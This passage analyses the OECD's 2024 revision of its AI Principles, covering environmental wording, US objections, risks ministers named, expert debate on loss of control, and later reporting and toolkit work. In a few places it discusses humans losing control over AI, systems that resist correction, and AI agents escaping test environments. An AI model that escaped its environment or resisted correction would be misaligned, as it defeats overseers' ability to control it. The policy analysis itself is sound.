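The OECD read much more into the environmental wording than it states. Paragraph 35 of the implementation report lists AI systems' energy and water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions and equipment disposal. It concludes that Principle 1.1 should be understood to endorse energy-efficient AI architectures and to encourage using AI for environmental protection and the shift to renewable energy. Two paragraphs later, the OECD called the proposed wording a "minor addition". It explained that a sustainable ecosystem under Principle 2.2 supports long-term social, environmental and economic well-being, partly by minimising its carbon footprint and use of resources.

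The Recommendation itself contains little to suggest a preference for efficient systems. Principle 1.1 presents sustainability as a benefit that responsible AI should bring about, not as a limit on what AI may consume. A company could train a very large model on coal power, use it to forecast floods and claim to follow the spirit of the principle. As examples of national policy on sustainable development, the report cites German funding for AI projects on environmental problems, Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing and a European digital model of the Earth. All of these use AI to help the environment, and none is a measure to reduce AI's own footprint.

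The Recommendation does not require anyone to measure or disclose energy or water use. Principle 1.5(c) does not list environmental damage among its risks, although the list is not exhaustive, and the transparency principle does not mention resource use. Principle 2.5(d) encourages governments to develop comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, but does not specifically mention indicators of AI's environmental effects.

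The case for adding the words anyway is that they give governments a basis for more detailed work, some of which was already under way. In 2022 the OECD had published a study on measuring the environmental impact of AI computing, and it had an expert group on computing and climate. The Digital Policy Committee was also reviewing a 2010 recommendation on information technology and the environment. The review found the text still relevant but in need of new terminology, a fuller approach to measurement and more on the private sector.

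On 4 June 2025, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025). It expressly covers AI systems and data centres, and follows equipment from the extraction of raw materials to electronic waste. It recommends that governments assess energy use, emissions and the consumption of water and rare earths, and that they encourage all relevant actors to measure their impact and report on it periodically. It also mentions rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more use and raises total consumption. Paragraph 35, which praises efficient architectures, does not mention this problem.

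This recommendation goes much further than the AI Principles, but it is still non-binding and calls on governments to encourage reporting. The OECD acknowledged that comprehensive data are scarce and the methods unsettled. In November 2025 it held an online session on putting the text into practice (OECD, *Advancing an environmentally sustainable digital transformation*, 2025). The next report to the Council is due in 2030.

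### The United States and the disputed terms

The United States approved the original Principles in May 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019) announced the decision for the Commerce Department and reported that 42 countries had approved them. The 2024 wording dates from the Biden administration.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the second Trump administration objected to some of the same vocabulary. The plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The implementation report had cited that framework as building on the OECD Principles.

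The plan also named the OECD among the international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. It complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" at odds with American values. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes this passage, which criticises the efforts as a group and makes no specific objection to the OECD's AI Recommendation.

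There appears to be no public record of a US objection to "misinformation" or "environmental sustainability" in the OECD's AI text. The nearest case is the environment recommendation of June 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *OECD Council Revised Recommendation on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025), the US delegation proposed three changes to the draft. Two removed references to specific policy instruments, and the third deleted "no later than" from a deadline. The EU note described all three as minor. The adopted text, which came a month before the Action Plan, still refers to combating climate change and to greenhouse gas emissions, so US negotiators either accepted those terms or did not press the point.

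The administration's actions on false information suggest firmer opposition. The Independent reported in September 2025 that the United States had ended agreements with European countries on identifying and exposing disinformation from Russia, China and Iran. James Rubin, who had led the State Department office behind the agreements, called this a "unilateral act of disarmament". Ending the agreements does not amount to rejecting Principle 1.2(a), because they concerned foreign governments' campaigns rather than the conduct of AI companies.

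Rhetoric about global AI governance has since hardened. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected to bureaucracy and centralised control, but the OECD Principles involve little of either because governments may apply them as they see fit. In June 2026, Nextgov reported that a State Department official saw value in co-ordinating on real-world harms but opposed global standards that could be shaped by Russia and China, neither of which is an OECD member.

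The OECD (2026) list of outcomes for that month's ministerial meeting includes no change to the AI Recommendation. The United States cannot delete the disputed words on its own, because OECD recommendations need the members' agreement. For the same reason, it could block stronger language on false information or energy use at the next review.

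## What ministers and officials said about AI risk

Ministers named false information more often than any other AI risk when they adopted the revision in May 2024. In April, the OECD had justified the override provision by citing the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. That risk does not appear in the Japanese prime minister's speech, the official summaries of the discussions or the ministers' joint paragraph on AI.

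### The side event and the session on AI

AI first came up on the morning of 2 May, at a side event of about 20 minutes before the opening ceremony. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spoke first, after a video about the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that Japan had led the year before. Kishida (2024), in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, predicted that AI would help with healthcare and climate change in ways once unthinkable. He then mentioned "the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation". Disinformation was the only risk he named, and he returned to it when he promised Japanese support for technology that verifies the originator of content. He also announced a centre in Tokyo for technical projects under the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative.

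The other speakers praised the Hiroshima process and, as far as the official summaries show, named no particular danger. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann stressed the need to implement both the Hiroshima outcomes and the revised Principles. Alejandro Encinas Nájera, Mexico's undersecretary for foreign trade, and Grace Fu, Singapore's minister for sustainability and trade relations, promised their countries' active participation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online and emphasised the importance of the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct. He also hoped that more countries of the Global South would take part. Japan hosted the event and wrote these summaries, so they may omit less flattering remarks.

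Ministers discussed AI themselves over a working lunch on 3 May. The OECD's *Draft Agenda* (2024) set aside 80 minutes for the session and two minutes for most speakers. Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired it, and the invited countries included Brazil, China and India, none of them OECD members. The agenda gave two examples of AI's risks: false information and the online abuse of vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. Its guiding questions were about the organisation's work:

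- What role should the OECD play in supporting the Recommendation's implementation, among its members and beyond?
- How should the OECD work with other forums, including the Hiroshima AI Process and the United Nations?
- Which perspectives should it concentrate on in future discussions of AI governance, given what those forums already do?

Ministers could have raised loss of control under the last question, but it is unknown whether any did. The account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), covers only Matsumoto's remarks, and the OECD does not appear to have published the other delegations' contributions. Matsumoto spoke about how fast generative AI had developed since 2019 and said the international interoperability of AI governance was crucial.

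The ministers adopted the revised Recommendation at the closing ceremony that afternoon. The agenda allotted 45 minutes to the ceremony, which also covered the adoption of revised recommendations on state-owned enterprises and lobbying. The lunchtime discussion is very unlikely to have changed the wording, since a draft was already ready for adoption.

### The AI paragraph in the ministerial statement

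Paragraph 9 of the OECD's *2024 Ministerial Council Statement* (2024) is the best evidence of what governments were willing to endorse jointly. The statement came from the 38 members, the European Union and four candidate countries. In that paragraph, ministers described misinformation, disinformation and algorithmic bias as "a major risk to our societies, democratic values and trust in institutions". Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a system's results, as when software for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others.

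Ministers also asked the OECD for an action plan on AI's effects on the labour market. They did not mention loss of control.

The omission is more noticeable because ministers looked forward to the OECD's contribution to the AI summits in Seoul and Paris, which the implementation report had cited as places where governments would discuss humans losing control over AI. Ministers asked the OECD to focus in such forums on false information, bias, jobs and inclusive access to AI.

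Ministers did not necessarily dismiss the more extreme risk. They adopted the override provision on the same day, and paragraph 9 had to cover data flows and science policy as well as AI. Joint statements also tend to include what nobody objects to, and in 2024 every government involved could agree that forged videos and biased software were a problem. Loss of control was more contentious, even among the OECD's advisers.

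### Japan's code of conduct and the call for interoperable rules

Japan used the meeting to connect the Principles to the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 had begun the process in May 2023, and that December its leaders endorsed a framework that included guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for these developers, while the OECD Principles apply to all AI and also address governments. In paragraph 9, ministers recognised that the Hiroshima texts "complement the implementation of the Recommendation". A company that builds a large model could therefore use the code as a more specific guide to what it should do under the Principles.

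Japan needed support beyond the G7 if the code was to become an international standard. At the side event, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of 49 countries and regions. The foreign ministry's list includes the European Union and every OECD member except Israel and Switzerland. Twelve other countries joined, and eight of them, including India, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation by December 2023. Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Ukraine had adhered to the Recommendation but were not on the list. Joining was a light commitment, since Kishida described the members as supporting the "spirit" of the process.

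Matsumoto's ministry said that the OECD began studying AI in response to Japanese proposals at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, and that the 2024 review proceeded in line with the Hiroshima outcomes. The OECD's implementation report also dates the work to 2016, but it starts with the organisation's own foresight forum and does not mention Takamatsu.

Japan's other theme was interoperability, meaning compatibility between different countries' AI rules. The revision made a matching change to Principle 2.3, on the policy environment. The OECD said in paragraph 69 of the implementation report that the old heading, "an enabling policy environment", was so broad that it could refer to many policies unrelated to AI. It proposed adding governance to the heading and making clear that interoperability applied to governance frameworks, as distinct from the technical compatibility of machines.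 The revised principle recommends that governments co-operate within and across jurisdictions, "as appropriate", to make these frameworks interoperable. It also recommends outcome-based approaches, which set the result a company must achieve and leave the method open.

After the meeting, Čorba and colleagues wrote that the goal was regulations that "may be different but not conflicting". They saw the shared definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle as the groundwork. Shared definitions help a company know that two laws cover the same product, but the laws can still impose different duties. If one country requires a developer to test whether a model can assist cyberattacks, and another only requires the developer to publish its test methods, a single file of evidence might satisfy both. Shared definitions will not resolve a conflict in which one country orders a company to delete a chatbot's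 answer and another protects that answer as free speech.

### What governments told the OECD about risk

The December 2023 questionnaire to the Working Party's delegates gives a more detailed but less reliable picture than the statement. For opportunities and risks, respondents had to choose five answers from a ready-made list. The question about risks covered those that generative AI posed to "national and regional goals", which may have led respondents to think more about economic and social policy and less about how future systems would behave.

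The OECD reported that adherents ranked cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the top risks, and that most regarded safety risks and worsening bias and discrimination as major too. Three governments also named threats to security, social division, and harm to human rights and democratic processes. Adherents saw productivity as the greatest opportunity, followed closely by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship.

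The note under the chart indicates that only seven respondents answered the question on risks. If so, "most" could mean four governments, fewer than a tenth of all adherents. The report does not identify the respondents, so it is unclear whether they were mainly G7 members, European countries or a wider mix. The ranking matches what ministers said in May, but so few responses cannot establish what adherents as a group feared.

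The questionnaire also asked about policy priorities. Respondents widely considered the governance of advanced AI the most important and most urgent. They also rated responsible use highly, followed by people's safety, the alignment of AI systems' objectives with human values, and data governance. Alignment is the priority most closely related to loss of control, since a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend may also resist correction. But the term is broad, and a government could equally have chosen it out of concern about chatbots that produce offensive replies.

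Most respondents thought that adherence had helped them, for instance as a basis for national strategies. Besides the difficulty of putting such general principles into practice, some reported a lack of technical knowledge or money. Adherents asked the OECD for several kinds of help:

- detailed guidelines, and the translation of the Principles into technical standards and certification;
- training and workshops for policymakers;
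- benchmarks and case studies to track implementation;
- expert advice on drafting and reviewing AI policies.

Several governments told the OECD that the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without further measures such as regulation. One of them, which the OECD did not name, wanted more work on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It argued that success would also depend on more standards and assurance techniques, which are methods for checking that a system is as safe as its developer claims. This was a good argument in 2024, and it is stronger now that AI agents have broken out of test environments.

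### Tangible risks, hypothetical risks and loss of control

The OECD's explanations of the revision are hard to reconcile on AI risk. In their post of 20 May 2024, Čorba and colleagues wrote that the Principles address "tangible" risks in areas such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy "rather than hypothetical scenarios". They said the OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios in other ways, such as scanning the horizon for what is likely in the medium term. Yet less than a month earlier, the OECD had given loss of control as the reason for the override provision, and sceptics in 2024 called such scenarios hypothetical.

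One way to reconcile them is to separate why a provision was added from what it covers. A means of shutting down a faulty system is useful against tangible failures, whatever prompted the drafters to add it. The post also describes the Principles as a framework for anticipating future risks, so it does not exclude those risks altogether. It carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. But two of them, Čorba and Iida, had at some point chaired the bodies responsible for the Principles, and they chose to reassure readers that the text was about the present. Čorba does not appear to have published a separate view on loss of control.

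Before the revision began, the OECD had set up an Expert Group on AI Futures to consider longer-term questions. The group first met on 13 July 2023, with 54 members from at least 21 countries. Its leaders were Francesca Rossi of IBM, Michael Schönstein of Germany's labour ministry and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Working Party's feedback shaped the group's plan, which was to review possible future risks and benefits, choose the most important, develop scenarios and recommend policies to governments.

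The notes of the meeting, *OECD Expert Group on AI Futures* (2023), show that members disagreed over whether artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, was a realistic prospect and whether it could threaten human existence. They also differed over how much attention these questions deserved compared with the effects of narrower systems already in use. Some thought that governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI Now Institute. They agreed to respect their differences instead of forcing a consensus. An advisory group can work that way, but a ministerial statement needs a consensus, which may be one reason why paragraph 9 kept to risks that were easier to agree on.

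Later work linked the longer-term questions more closely to policy. On 14 November 2024 the OECD published a paper on future AI risks, benefits and policy needs, which the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* summarises as a call for proactive governance. *Projects*, a web page by the OECD analyst Eunseo Dana Choi, lists a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI and a panel on the subject with the UK's AI Safety Institute. A threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. Unlike the override provision, agreed thresholds would give regulators something to test.

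By December 2026 the OECD's website carried a guest post that treated escapes by AI agents as a present concern. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It argues that governments often cannot estimate the probability or severity of such risks, and that waiting for conclusive data may mean acting too late. It recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course. This approach avoids the dispute over which risks are hypothetical, because a government can prepare for a failure without first agreeing on how likely it is. The post does not represent the OECD's official position.

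### Unions, business and civil society

Trade unions were the sharpest critics among the groups that the OECD formally consults. The Trade Union Advisory Committee's submission to ministers (TUAC, 2024) included a section titled "Humans in control of artificial intelligence", by which it meant control over working life. TUAC objected to software that speeds up work, monitors employees or helps employers obstruct union organising. It cited OECD surveys in which 85% of respondents in finance and 76% in manufacturing said AI had increased their pace of work.

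TUAC concluded that these risks call for binding legislation because soft law (standards without legal force) is insufficient. Its example was the principles that technology companies publish, but the reasoning applies equally to the OECD's. TUAC was milder after the meeting. In *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue*, it welcomed the strengthened Recommendation as a positive step. Its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, called the Recommendation a "starting point" and urged governments to develop and update regulation.

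She was less pleased with the ministerial statement, which does not mention trade unions, collective bargaining or social dialogue, the OECD's term for talks between employers, workers and governments. The Recommendation, which ministers adopted the same afternoon, does call for social dialogue as AI changes jobs.

The draft agenda listed Business at OECD and TUAC among the participants in the AI session, but not the two bodies that represent civil society and internet engineers. No reaction to the revision seems to be available from Business at OECD or the civil society council. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce later backed the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code as a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI governance. Large software companies sell in many countries, so they have an obvious interest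 in answering one set of questions instead of several.

### What came of the ministers' requests

That scheme is the most visible result. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) explains that the OECD developed it at the G7's request so that organisations could report publicly on how they apply the code of conduct. It started in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris, and the OECD published 25 reports that year. A simpler second version followed in May 2026. It has tick-box answers, which make organisations easier to compare, and new questions about AI agents. The OECD received another 31 reports between June and September, and will use the reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in a larger analysis.

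The scheme is also a modest test of interoperability. *Bridging frameworks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, says the scheme complements the European Union's rules but acknowledges that the two differ.

The reports contain some information on the risk that ministers left out. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. That is low, given that an agent's connections largely determine how much damage it can do if it misbehaves. Organisations describe their own practices and choose whether to report at all, so the careful ones are probably overrepresented, though a firm may also follow practices that it left out of its answer.

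Governments complained that the Principles are hard to apply, which led to the AI Policy Toolkit. Costa Rica, which chaired the 2025 ministerial meeting, led the project. According to *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD gathered ideas at workshops in Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America between August 2025 and March 2026, and took written comments from delegates. It released the first version in June 2026. In *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit*, Bogantes Zamora (2026) argued that, for governments, agreeing on principles is usually easier than finding concrete examples of how others made them work.

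The toolkit helps officials map their country's policies, identify gaps and find examples from elsewhere. Its questions depend on a country's circumstances, so a country without suitable computing hardware will not get a question about access to high-performance computing. The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit*, a page of frequently asked questions, says the toolkit does not grade policies or recommend mandatory approaches. The toolkit meets the request for practical examples, but does less for the governments that wanted technical standards or the one that doubted whether the Principles work against frontier AI. It is unclear whether the OECD has produced the labour-market action plan that ministers requested.

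AI stayed on the agenda at the next two ministerial meetings, but the form of the outcome changed. The OECD (2024) announced a joint statement by ministers at the end of the 2024 meeting. The 2025 meeting included a session on AI governance and global collaboration, and its published outcome was the *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM* (OECD, 2025), for which Costa Rica took sole responsibility. A chair's statement does not need every member's approval, so it is weaker evidence of what governments agree on.

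The June 2026 meeting was about industrial policy. The OECD (2026) agenda had no session devoted to AI, only one on digital and emerging technologies. In the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), Finland supported developing AI responsibly, in line with the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima process. It called for guardrails and human oversight in a passage on working conditions, and for closer co-operation to stop sensitive technology from leaking. The statement doesn't mention loss of control, or disinformation, which ministers had called a major risk two years earlier.
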